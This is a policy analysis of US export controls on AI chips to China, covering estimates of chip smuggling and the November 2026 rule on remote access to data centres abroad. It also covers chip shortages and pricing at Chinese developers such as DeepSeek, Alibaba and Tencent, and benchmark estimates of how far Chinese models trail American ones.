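Nanos and colleagues call smuggling undeniable, and the public part of their evidence is customs data. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan reports exporting to China. They explain that China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them. A server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China therefore appears in China's figures as an import from Taiwan and in Taiwan's as an export to Malaysia.

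The gap shows that many Taiwanese servers reach China through other countries, but not which chips are inside them. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China.

The prices are better evidence. Servers in the Indonesian and Malaysian data average $350,000 to $450,000 each, even though the data include cheaper, ordinary servers, and in 2026 the average jumped above the American average. Eight RTX Pro 5500s, the graphics cards that need no US licence, would cost only about $91,000. Eight H200s would cost $216,000 at the price offered to Chinese buyers, not counting the rest of the server. An average near $400,000 is hard to explain unless the servers contain large numbers of top-end AI chips.

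Memory was expensive everywhere in 2026, which must have raised all server prices somewhat. Customs offices may also count a whole rack as one unit. If one rack of 72 B200s cost $3.6 million and nine ordinary servers cost $40,000 each, the ten units would average $396,000, although nine contained nothing restricted. There would then be far fewer AI servers than the average price suggests. But the rack would still account for 91 percent of the money, so the $11 billion would not shrink much.

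The public data also account for only part of the larger estimate. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, $11 billion buys 220,000 chips, which would need at most about 0.45 gigawatts, less than a third of the estimated 1.5 gigawatts. SemiAnalysis bases the rest on private sources and on its finding that factories ship more GPUs than it can locate in data centres outside China. Smuggling could explain that gap, but chips in warehouses or unreported data centres could too. SemiAnalysis believes re-exports from the United States are the largest source of smuggled chips, but Southeast Asian trade data can't confirm this.

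Estimates of China's total computing power provide another check on the number of smuggled chips. ChinaTalk puts the total at 2.7 million H100-equivalents. If Chinese companies rent 30 percent of that abroad, 1.9 million are inside China. A800s, H800s, H20s and Huawei's chips from 2024 and 2025 make up as much as 1.3 million of these. That leaves about 560,000 for smuggled chips and everything else, a little less than Epoch AI's smuggling estimate and half of SemiAnalysis's lowest. Starting from the Institute for Progress's higher total and also subtracting Huawei's 2026 output leaves about 800,000.

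Adding the chips smuggled in 2026 to Epoch AI's estimate gives 880,000 to 1.16 million H100-equivalents, close to SemiAnalysis's low figure. The tighter national totals lower that range, so smugglers had probably brought in between 700,000 and 1.1 million by late 2026. That is about as much computing as Chinese companies rented, and two to three times what the A800s and H800s supplied.

### What the November rule restricts

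The new rule, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), applies to data centres outside the United States. A supplier now needs a licence to ship advanced AI chips to a data centre that it knows provides, or will provide, a significant volume of computing to companies from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A company counts as being from the country where its ultimate parent is headquartered, so ByteDance can't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

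BIS set the limit at 12 million TPP. National Law Review (2026) works out how many chips it takes to exceed it:

| Nvidia chip | TPP of one chip | Chips needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

This is a low limit. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration never enforced, would have let each customer buy more than twice as much a year without a licence. With 757 H100s, a company could repeat DeepSeek's V3 training run in about five months at the efficiency DeepSeek achieved, but a run of Grok 4's size would take 53 years.

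The limit also counts all of a data centre's Chinese customers together, and treats data centres that share work over a network as one. Chinese companies would need more than 1,300 separate data centres to rent a million H100-equivalents without exceeding the limit. Small customers can therefore continue as before, but large developers need data centres with licences.

BIS will decide on licence applications case by case, so it could approve many of them, as it did for the H200. If a data centre refuses to give enough information about how it checks its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of the prohibited use, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking questions. The rule also covers computing that a company from an unrestricted country rents to train models for a Chinese company, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

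BIS has given data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or stop. Those that continue without one after that "face future export restrictions". For the argument about delay, the deadline is a specific date on which one supply of computing should shrink.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products, posts or videos that a website shows each user. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption matters to companies such as ByteDance, whose TikTok app depends on recommendations. But it applies only if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS and the customer uses the computing exclusively for recommendations, so a company that also trained a language model on the same chips would not qualify.

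To curb smuggling, the rule also requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer wants them for, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. BIS names only these five countries in its summary, but Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. Buyers headquartered in the United States don't need this licence if their suppliers report the shipments every month, but they still have to respect the limit on Chinese customers. An American cloud company can therefore ship Blackwells to its own data centre in Malaysia, but needs a licence if it plans to rent 400 of them to Alibaba.

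The licence requirement should make it harder to divert chips through Southeast Asia. It does not address smuggling directly from the United States, which SemiAnalysis thinks accounts for more chips.

### Data centres inside the United States

Chinese companies can still rent chips in the United States. The rule covers exports and transfers within foreign countries, and a chip in an American data centre has not been exported, as National Law Review explains. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may even build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

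A customer in Beijing can thus legally use 10,000 Blackwells in Texas without a licence, but would need one to use the same chips in Malaysia. This gap works against BIS's stated aim of preventing Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips. It may matter less than it seems, because Chinese companies would have to compete with American ones for scarce data-centre capacity, and their work would be where the US government could most easily inspect it or shut it off.

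### Whether BIS may regulate a service

BIS advised in 2009 that the export rules don't cover computing sold as a service, and confirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale adds that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it had none.

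For new shipments, BIS can reasonably answer that it is regulating the export of the chip, based on what the buyer intends to do with it, rather than the rental. BIS already restricts other exports by end use, and it calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls".

The argument is weaker for chips that are already abroad. The rule covers them by counting a change of use as a transfer, even if the chips never move, but existing operators may not have changed how they use theirs. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition these operators' licences would lift.

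An operator that won in court on this point could still lose its supply of chips. The stated penalty for continuing without a licence is restrictions on future exports, and BIS can refuse to license new shipments without proving that renting out the old chips was illegal. Few data centres could grow for long without new Nvidia chips, so the threat may make most operators comply.

BIS also claims that some of these arrangements have been illegal since 2023. A rule from October of that year requires a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China. BIS now says the rule always applied when a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data centre, meaning that it used more than half of the total computing. It advises companies that broke the rule to report themselves.

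The old test concerns the Chinese company's share of a data centre, while the new one concerns the amount of computing, so they can give different results:

| Data centre | Older control, as BIS now reads it | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s, of which a Chinese company rents 2,000 | Not covered, at 20 percent | Covered, at 31.7 million TPP |
| 600 H100s, of which a Chinese company rents 400 | Covered, at 67 percent | Not covered, at 6.3 million TPP |

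Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past arrangements significant but contestable. They do look weak, because BIS did not withdraw its 2009 and 2014 opinions when it issued the 2023 rule, the rule didn't mention rented computing, and BIS later backed a bill to fill the gap. BIS's better argument is that "for an entity" must mean more than "to an entity", and a data centre built for one Chinese tenant fits the first phrase well.

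Even a weak claim can frighten suppliers, because any company that has shipped chips since 2023 to a data centre whose main tenant is Chinese now has to consider whether BIS might pursue it for that sale.

BIS is part of the Commerce Department, but it announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. WilmerHale reads this as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue it. The rule is interim and open to public comment until 19 January 2027, so BIS could still change the limit or the treatment of existing data centres.

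### First effects on suppliers and lenders

Suppliers reacted within days and went further than the rule required. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries on the list, according to a report in the Korean newspaper Chosun Biz cited by Nanos and colleagues. Dell and Supermicro, two large server makers, reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. The rule allowed these deliveries with a licence, and BIS let shipments already in transit continue for 30 days. The halt also affects customers with no Chinese connection, so it probably won't last in this form once suppliers know how BIS handles licence applications.

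Bankers also paused work on a $480 million loan to buy Nvidia chips for a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance, Kok and colleagues report. At $50,000 a chip, including its share of the server, the loan would pay for about 9,600 chips, at least a dozen times the limit. If BIS refused the licence, the data centre could not repay the loan from ByteDance's rent. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that the rule may affect those who finance data centres abroad, as well as those who own or supply them.

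Some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips. Existing capacity could therefore shrink before the 90 days end, and an operator that has sold its chips can't serve its Chinese customers even if BIS later grants a licence.

Chinese companies had tried to secure computing capacity abroad before the rule came. Reuters reported the scramble on 12 November, a few days before the announcement. Buyers who moved quickly enough in earlier rounds of controls got chips they could keep, but early customers this time gained at most three months of assured use, after which they depend on the operator's licence. Within days of the announcement, Tencent and Alibaba told investors that the rule could delay models or data centres.

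### China's response and the bills in Congress

Analysts expect the rule to strengthen Beijing's policy of favouring Chinese chips. Tan Kong Yam, an economist at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told Kok and colleagues that China had learned not to depend on the goodwill of American executives, however influential. The start-ups Moonshot and MiniMax are the least able to adjust. Benjamin Ho of Maybank, a Malaysian bank, expects that they would have to rent computing from larger rivals, which invested early in their own data centres.

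The Chinese government could replace much of the lost computing faster by letting the H200s in Hong Kong into the mainland. Their combined computing power is about 60 percent of the million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies were expected to rent at the end of 2026.

A source at a leading Chinese laboratory told Nikkei Asia that Chinese developers also fear the United States will next restrict their open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

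The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would give BIS explicit power to restrict the use of controlled chips through cloud services. The House passed it by a large majority in January 2026, according to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, but it had not become law when BIS issued the rule. The bill would remove most of the doubt about BIS's authority. It might also let BIS cover data centres in the United States, because it would apply to foreign customers' access to chips as well as to the movement of chips.

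To counter smuggling, the Chip Security Act would require security mechanisms on exported AI chips to help detect diversion. The American chip industry opposes it. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), John Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, called the mechanisms untested and potentially infeasible, and argued that they could undermine trust in American chips abroad. The mechanisms would mainly affect future sales and do little about the hundreds of thousands of restricted chips already in China.

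Congress was also considering the MATCH Act on chipmaking machines. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

### How much computing the rule could take away

The effect depends on how many licences BIS grants and on how fast computing grows inside China. The table starts from the Institute for Progress's figures for the end of 2026, when Chinese companies would have had 4 million H100-equivalents, 1 million of them rented. The last column replaces the institute's high projection for growth inside China with 1 million H100-equivalents, a little more than Huawei alone might add in 2027.

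| Rented computing in 2027 | Rented at the end of 2027 | China's total, with the institute's growth at home | China's total, with one million added at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows as projected before the rule | 2.8 million | 8.4 million | 6.8 million |
| Stays level, because BIS licenses only existing capacity | 1.0 million | 6.6 million | 5.0 million |
| Ends | None | 5.6 million | 4.0 million |

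In the worst case, China's computing power would not grow in 2027. It would grow by a quarter if existing data centres kept their Chinese customers but could not expand. According to Epoch AI, the world's computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, so Chinese developers would fall behind quickly in either case. If capacity at home grew as the institute projects, China would have 40 percent more computing power than a year before, even after a complete end to renting.

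A complete end to renting abroad is unlikely, since BIS can grant licences, small customers stay under the limit, and Chinese companies can still rent in the United States. But losing only the expected growth would deprive them of 1.8 million H100-equivalents, more than all the A800s, H800s, H20s and Huawei chips they had acquired by the end of 2025. If BIS enforces the deadline in February, chip rental prices in China should rise faster than elsewhere during the spring of 2027, and the effect should appear in new models from about the middle of the year.

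## Signs of shortage at Chinese AI developers

Chinese AI companies were rationing chips long before the United States restricted rented computing in November 2026. Some of the evidence is on the record, in price lists and statements to investors, but much of it comes from unnamed insiders and sellers' asking prices. Sellers benefit when chips seem scarce, so asking prices may overstate the shortage.

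### Rationing from 2023 to 2025

The first signs appeared within weeks of the October 2023 rule. Two people close to Alibaba's cloud business said it had stopped taking most new customers for services that ran on Nvidia's powerful chips, according to Al Bayan's *«علي بابا» ورحلة العودة إلى المستقبل* (2023). Alibaba's departments were competing for computing power, and the company planned to raise GPU rents for existing customers by 30 to 50 percent. Alibaba had only just lost access to the A800 and H800, so its stock was probably near its largest. It was rationing chips because it could not count on buying more, so export controls can constrain a company well before its stockpile runs out.

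Tencent said the same month that it had enough chips for its own model, but it planned to move inference to weaker chips and keep the best ones for training (South China Morning Post's *Tencent can shoulder latest US tech export restrictions*). In August 2025 it said it had enough chips to train models for several years (ServerNews' *Tencent*). Yet that year it told investors that a shortage was holding back its cloud business. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, had said in May that the company could manage with fewer chips because it no longer accepted the American view that better models needed ever larger clusters, and because making inference twice as efficient would be like doubling its GPUs (Tom's Hardware's *China’s Tencent boasts of 'strong stockpile' of AI GPUs*). Tencent therefore had enough chips for a modest training plan, and the shortage affected its cloud customers first.

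By November 2025, Alibaba was openly giving GPUs to customers who used many of its cloud services ahead of those who only rented a few GPUs for simple inference. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company could not install servers as fast as demand grew, according to ServerNews' *Сословное право доступа*. He also said that GPUs three to five years old were running at full capacity, so Alibaba had little idle hardware in its data centres. Wu was answering fears of an AI bubble, which gave him a reason to emphasise demand.

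The Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by Mint that month, cited people familiar with the matter as saying that the Chinese government had begun to intervene in how SMIC allocated its production, to give Huawei priority. The authorities had also contributed to the shortage by telling state-owned data centres to stop using Nvidia chips, and some centres had removed chips already in service.

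Nvidia disputed that there was a shortage. A spokesman told the newspaper that China had more than enough domestic AI chips for any military use, "with millions left to spare". Nvidia was lobbying to sell in China and had an interest in portraying the controls as useless. The claim is also hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's estimate that Huawei, the largest Chinese supplier, would make 805,000 Ascend chips that year.

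### Why DeepSeek's next model took so long

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and updated its models later that year, but its next generation, V4, did not appear until April 2026. Reports gave three explanations for the wait, all from unnamed insiders:

- DeepSeek lacked chips. People familiar with its operations told the Wall Street Journal that a shortage had delayed its latest model in 2025.
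- DeepSeek had trouble training on Chinese chips. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly had to fall back on Nvidia chips for new model* relays another Wall Street Journal report, in which insiders said the company had tried chips from Huawei and others, got poor results, and switched to allegedly smuggled Nvidia chips for some training tasks.
- DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, was not satisfied with the model. This doesn't explain what was wrong with it.

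All three could be true, since a company short of Nvidia chips has a reason to try Huawei's, and poor training results would leave its chief executive dissatisfied. The first two come from the same newspaper, so their agreement is weaker support than two independent reports would be. Outside analysts quoted in Daily Sabah's *Industry awaits DeepSeek's new model seen as test of China's AI* also blamed the delay on limited access to Nvidia chips and the work of adapting to Chinese ones, but they were inferring these causes from the delay itself.

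DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), provides enough detail to check the first explanation. The larger version, V4-Pro, activates 49 billion parameters per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, its pre-training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, three times as many as V3's. At V3's efficiency, the 10,000 H800s that DeepSeek reportedly owned could have done this in 33 days and pre-trained the smaller V4-Flash in another eight.

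DeepSeek therefore probably had enough chips for the final pre-training runs, even without new purchases. A shortage could still have delayed V4, because the same chips had to serve users, run experiments and generate text for reinforcement learning. The estimate leaves out those uses and the extra computation that long texts require.

The new design may have taken time for reasons unrelated to chips. DeepSeek changed how the model handles long texts, how its layers connect and which algorithm updates its parameters. It found that an existing version of the new connections often made training numerically unstable, so it had to modify them.

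DeepSeek's pre-training compute tripled in the 16 months between V3 and V4, or grew about 2.3-fold a year, while the largest training runs worldwide had been growing fivefold a year. A chip shortage would slow growth in this way, although DeepSeek may also have preferred a cheaper model.

### Which chips trained V4

A senior US official told Reuters in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its upcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, but would not say how the government knew (The Straits Times' *China’s DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*). After the release, two unnamed people in the semiconductor industry said that DeepSeek had trained V4 on Nvidia chips, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms push beyond Nvidia as DeepSeek turns to Huawei*. DeepSeek advertised that V4 could run on Huawei's chips.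 Its technical report describes testing one method for moving data between chips on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware, but this doesn't establish which chips V4 was trained on.

In November, Will DePue published technical evidence from the models' own parameters in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. Before training, a program fills a model with pseudo-random numbers, and their arrangement depends on how many processing units the GPU has. Training leaves a few of these numbers almost unchanged. DePue compared them with the results of about 6 trillion combinations of starting values and chip configurations, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*. He reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of V4-Flash's parameters on a real Blackwell B300, 445 of them exactly, but did not reproduce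 them on an H100.

The match shows which kind of chip created the starting values. A developer could in principle start a model on one kind of chip and train it on another, but would have little reason to, and DePue found Blackwell traces in six models from four companies. The traces cannot show whether a company owned, rented or smuggled the chips. Soha also notes that no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical GPUs and the public code did not yet include the data for V4-Pro.

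DeepSeek probably trained V4 on Nvidia chips, and probably trained at least V4-Flash on Blackwells. This fits reports that DeepSeek was disappointed with Huawei's chips, and it means the company went to some trouble to get hardware it could not legally import. However, it doesn't show how many months of the delay were caused by chip problems. US controls wouldn't account for all of those months either, since Beijing was also pressing companies to use Chinese chips.

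DePue found traces of Hopper, the chip generation that includes the H800 and H20, in the newest models he examined from Alibaba, Zhipu and Tencent. These companies may still have been training on stockpiled chips in 2026, but the traces could also come from H200s or smuggled H100s, which are Hoppers too.

Chinese developers had begun to use Chinese chips for some training. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, June 2026) reported that Huawei's chips had been used to refine a DeepSeek model, but that Chinese chips still struggled with training in general. Zhipu said it had trained an image generator entirely on Huawei chips. In September, two people said DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told investors that he expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter (The Information, *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips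 to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*).

### DeepSeek's prices in 2026

DeepSeek's pricing is better evidence of a shortage than the accounts of its delay. When it released V4 in April, it charged up to 12 times as much for V4-Pro as for V4-Flash and blamed "constraints in high-end compute capacity". *China's DeepSeek makes permanent 75% cut in V4-Pro AI model prices* (Sultan and Baptista, 2026) reports that DeepSeek expected V4-Pro's price to fall sharply once Huawei's Ascend 950 systems arrived in large numbers in the second half of the year.

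In May DeepSeek made a 75 percent discount on V4-Pro permanent, but by July it was planning to double its prices at peak hours to spread demand over the day (DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek V4 introduces utility-style AI pricing* (2026)). In August it raised prices by up to 1,100 percent for V4-Pro and 400 percent for V4-Flash, as Caixin's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro正式版上线 调用价格大幅上涨* (2026) reports. If the 1,100 percent increase is relative to the discounted May price, it took V4-Pro to three times its launch price.

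Charging double at busy hours makes most sense when a company lacks the chips to serve everyone at once, though a company can also raise prices just to earn more. The May discount is evidence against a severe shortage that spring. By August, either Huawei's systems were late or demand had grown faster than DeepSeek expected, and both are plausible. The price of Huawei's 950PR had already risen about 20 percent after V4's release, and analysts expected production to fall short of demand (Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*).

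### What Nvidia chips cost in autumn 2026

Prices for the best Nvidia chips in China rose steeply in 2026. The figures below come from Reuters' report on the H200s held in Hong Kong, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, and the Shanghai Metals Market (SMM), a price-reporting company that also tracks computing. The SMM figures are from *Indexes Edge Up for Two Cards; H200 Rental at 98,000*, *H100 long-term contract at 87,000, 910C first quoted at 66,000* and *A100 monthly rental prices catch up on October 9* (2026). Each price is for a server with eight chips, except for the B300 system.

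| Offer | Price | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 server, mainland China | Over 6 million yuan ($900,000), about three times the price a year earlier | End of October | One unnamed person, Reuters |
| H200 server, Hong Kong, not for the mainland | $720,000 to $750,000 | Late September | Asking price, SMM |
| B300 system, mainland China | $2.8 million, against about $600,000 abroad | October | Press reports, Tom's Hardware |
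| H200 server, monthly rent | 132,000 yuan on a five-year contract | 9 October | Asking price, SMM |
| H100 server, monthly rent near Shanghai | 82,500 yuan on average, rising | Late September | Price index, SMM |
| H800 server, monthly rent | 69,000 yuan, down from 76,000 in August | 21 September | Asking prices, SMM |

The H200's price tripled in the year the United States legalised its sale to China. In October 2025, when the chip was still banned, a server cost roughly $300,000 on the mainland. Eight chips alone would cost $216,000 at Nvidia's later price for Chinese buyers, so smuggled H200s carried only a modest premium. Plausible causes of the increase are growing demand, expensive memory, Beijing's limit on imports and Nvidia's own measures against resellers, but not a tighter US rule on the H200. Nvidia more than halved the number of its authorised Asian buyers, according to Tom's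 Hardware.

SMM's prices suggest that only part of the H200's cost came from getting it into mainland China. In late September, sellers in Shenzhen were already asking 6 million yuan per server for a batch of 128. That was 20 to 25 percent more than the price of servers in Hong Kong that buyers could not take to the mainland, and taxes may account for some of the difference.

The B300 is different because the United States bans its sale to China. Chinese buyers paid 4.7 times the international price. Worldwide demand raises the price everywhere, so it can't explain that gap. Most of the gap must be the cost and risk of getting around US controls. Of these prices, the B300's is the clearest sign that the controls make computing more expensive for Chinese companies.

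In early September, a customer offered 100,000 yuan a month per H100 server for a three-month rental, 18 percent above the top of the usual range, but found none available. SMM called this the first such case in the current round of price rises, so such failures were not yet common.

H800 rents fell over the same weeks. The H800 made up much of the 2023 stockpile, so its rent should have risen if Chinese companies were desperate for any capable chip. At 69,000 yuan a month for a server, an H800 cost about $1.80 an hour to rent, less than the $2 that DeepSeek assumed in its 2024 estimate of V3's training cost. SMM says that customers were moving to faster chips. The H800's main weakness is its slow links between chips, so the scarcity was probably greatest in chips suited to large training clusters.

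Buyers seemed to expect the shortage to last. An H200 server bought for 6 million yuan and rented out at 132,000 yuan a month takes about 45 months to earn back its price, excluding electricity. Someone who buys at that price in late 2026 is counting on a chip that is already two generations old to still rent well in 2030.

### What companies said in November 2026

Kok and colleagues report that Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank, said buyers such as DeepSeek were waiting more than a year for the latest Chinese chips. This is one analyst's account, and it doesn't quite fit Liang's hope of receiving Huawei training chips in the fourth quarter, unless DeepSeek ordered them much earlier. Ho also said SMIC was using 98 percent of its capacity, close to the company's own figure for all its chips.

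Chinese start-ups had trouble renting chips even before the new US rule. One source told CNBC that a proposed deal would have required Moonshot to pay 30 to 50 percent more upfront than a non-Chinese customer, according to Tom's Hardware. Data-centre operators and their lenders were already allowing for a possible ban. Moonshot was also discussing renting at least 8,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Europe to serve its users. MiniMax rents much of its computing at home and abroad, so it could face the same terms. The Financial Times reported that Nvidia had verbally told cloud partners to sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese companies, but Nvidia has not confirmed this.

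Tencent's statements changed most after the rule. Lau told investors on 18 November that the company's next Hunyuan model would probably take longer to develop. "Everyone is actually having less compute, advanced compute, to work with," he said (CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*). According to ServerNews, Oracle had also dropped a deal to rent Tencent 100,000 chips. That is ten times the number of H200s Tencent had received by August. But Tencent's strategy chief, James Mitchell, said its cloud business mainly ran inference, which now needed a "surprisingly limited number" of domestic chips (The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue*).

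A day later, Wu said Alibaba might lower its target for data-centre capacity and cut its investment. Fong's *Alibaba bets on T-Head chips as US closes remote AI compute loophole* puts the target at more than 20 gigawatts by 2032. Wu expected computing in China to be tightest in 2027 and 2028. He forecast that Alibaba's cloud revenue growth would slow to between 30 and 45 percent in the next financial year, then recover to over 50 percent in 2028. He also said Alibaba was already training its next Qwen model on its own T-Head chips and would train mainly on them in 2027 and 2028 (HK01's *阿里巴巴業績會｜擬下調算力目標及資本開支 押注平頭哥國產算力*).

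Wu's forecasts have dates, so investors can check them. But Alibaba had other reasons to spend less, since its quarterly investment had risen 60 percent and it had spent 34.5 billion yuan more cash than it took in. Tencent's spending shows that Chinese companies could still buy equipment. The company invested 166 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, more than twice its total for 2025, though some of the increase must have been due to higher prices.

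### Less supply or more demand

A shortage can develop because fewer chips arrive or because companies want more of them. Prices rise in both cases, but deliveries fall only in the first. According to IDC, shipments of AI chips in China grew roughly 5 percent in the first half of 2026, so the shortage developed because demand grew quickly and supply did not keep up.

Dowson Tong, who runs Tencent's cloud business, said before the November rule that computing was scarce worldwide because AI agents for programming and office work were using far more tokens (HK01's *騰訊季績前夕 湯道生率先曝AI最新部署 算力緊張至2026下半年*). Tencent's own agent, WorkBuddy, has about 10 million users who consume more than 100 trillion tokens a day, or about 10 million each, according to ServerNews. American companies face the same growth in demand.

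Tom's Hardware puts China's supply in 2026 at up to 3.5 million AI chips and demand at well over 5 million, which would leave at least 30 percent of demand unmet. These figures are rough. IDC counted about 2 million chips in the first half alone, so the supply estimate may be too low or leave out some kinds of chip. Demand is even harder to measure, because companies may order more than they need.

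US controls can still bite when demand causes the shortage, because they stop Chinese companies from responding as American ones do. An American company short of computing can buy a B300 system for about $600,000 if it is willing to wait. A Chinese company has to pay several times that on the black market, rent abroad or use slower chips. The difference between Chinese and foreign prices is therefore a better measure of the controls' effect than the increase in Chinese prices. By that measure, the controls had a large effect on Blackwells and a much smaller one on H200s, which were scarce on the mainland partly by Beijing's choice.

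The signs of shortage don't match the dates when stockpiles were expected to run out. Alibaba was turning away customers in November 2023, when its stockpile was still new, and H800 rental prices were falling almost three years later. None of the companies attributed its shortage to a particular stockpile running out. In November 2026, they blamed the loss of rented computing, which they had never been able to stockpile.

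## Whether a shortage of chips slows frontier development

Chinese developers have had trouble getting the best chips since 2022. Since 2023, their models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, according to Epoch AI. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months, and every model at the frontier has come from the United States. Whether the gap grows as chips run short depends on how much computing power a follower needs to keep up.

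### How far behind the models are

Epoch AI measures these gaps with its Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. One widely used figure is the gap between open-weight and closed models, regardless of country. Epoch AI found that the best open model was an average of four months behind the best closed one from January to May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

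Four months is a lenient estimate. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch AI resamples the test results many times and counts an open model as level with a closed one if the open model comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of the samples. If the open model must have the higher score, the gap is six months. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

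As scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the estimated lag also depends on how an analyst treats the time between releases. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6. GPT-5, released eight and a half months before K2.6, scored 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months before K2.6, scored 153.5. Drawing a straight line between the two US models' scores gives a lag of about seven months.

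CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated that DeepSeek's V4-Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of two months. The difference came from tests that DeepSeek had not reported. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites programs in another language, V4-Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. On a public set of hard science questions, V4-Pro scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96 percent. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also writes the export controls, but it committed to its tests in advance and reproduced DeepSeek's score on the science questions.

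CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026) rated that model, released in June, as level with GPT-5.2 from the previous December. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro only on hacking tasks, and it warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from the results. The latest estimates, from the autumn, are in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

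| Tester | What it compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, general ability, since 2023 | 7 on average |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, general ability, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro, general ability | about 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, general ability | about 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyber | about 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, cyber | 4 to 7 |
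| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, cyber, October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, reasoning about furniture assembly from photos, September 2026 | about 7 |

These figures show no clear trend. UK AISI had measured a cyber gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so by its tests the gap narrowed. Epoch AI's gap between open and closed models widened by a month. Both changes are small compared with the past range of four to 14 months.

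A strong release can briefly make the gap seem to vanish. Lambert (2026) writes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that every four to six months a new open model sets off talk that open models have never been closer. In July 2026 that model was Moonshot's Kimi K3, which beat the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models in a front-end coding test (Axios, *China just erased America's AI lead*, 2026). Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, placed K3 third in the world that month. By September, newer American models had pushed it down to ninth (The Korea Times, *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, 2026).

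K3 was well behind the best American models on cyber tasks even in July. The most serious result in the exploit test was running the attacker's own code on the target. K3 never managed this in 41 tasks, while the American models did it in an average of 20, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

Two comparisons from the autumn seem to disagree about how far Chinese models trail American ones. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, put the best Chinese model only 3 percent behind on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, down from 15 percent earlier in the year (The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026)). In late November, the best Chinese model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index and the best American one 65 (Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may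 fall behind*). The two comparisons used different tests and different models, and Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, which slightly lowered Chinese scores. Percentage gaps between scores also look small when both models are near the top of a scale. The LiveBench scores were 81.1 and 83.4, so the Chinese model lost 14 percent more points than the American one.

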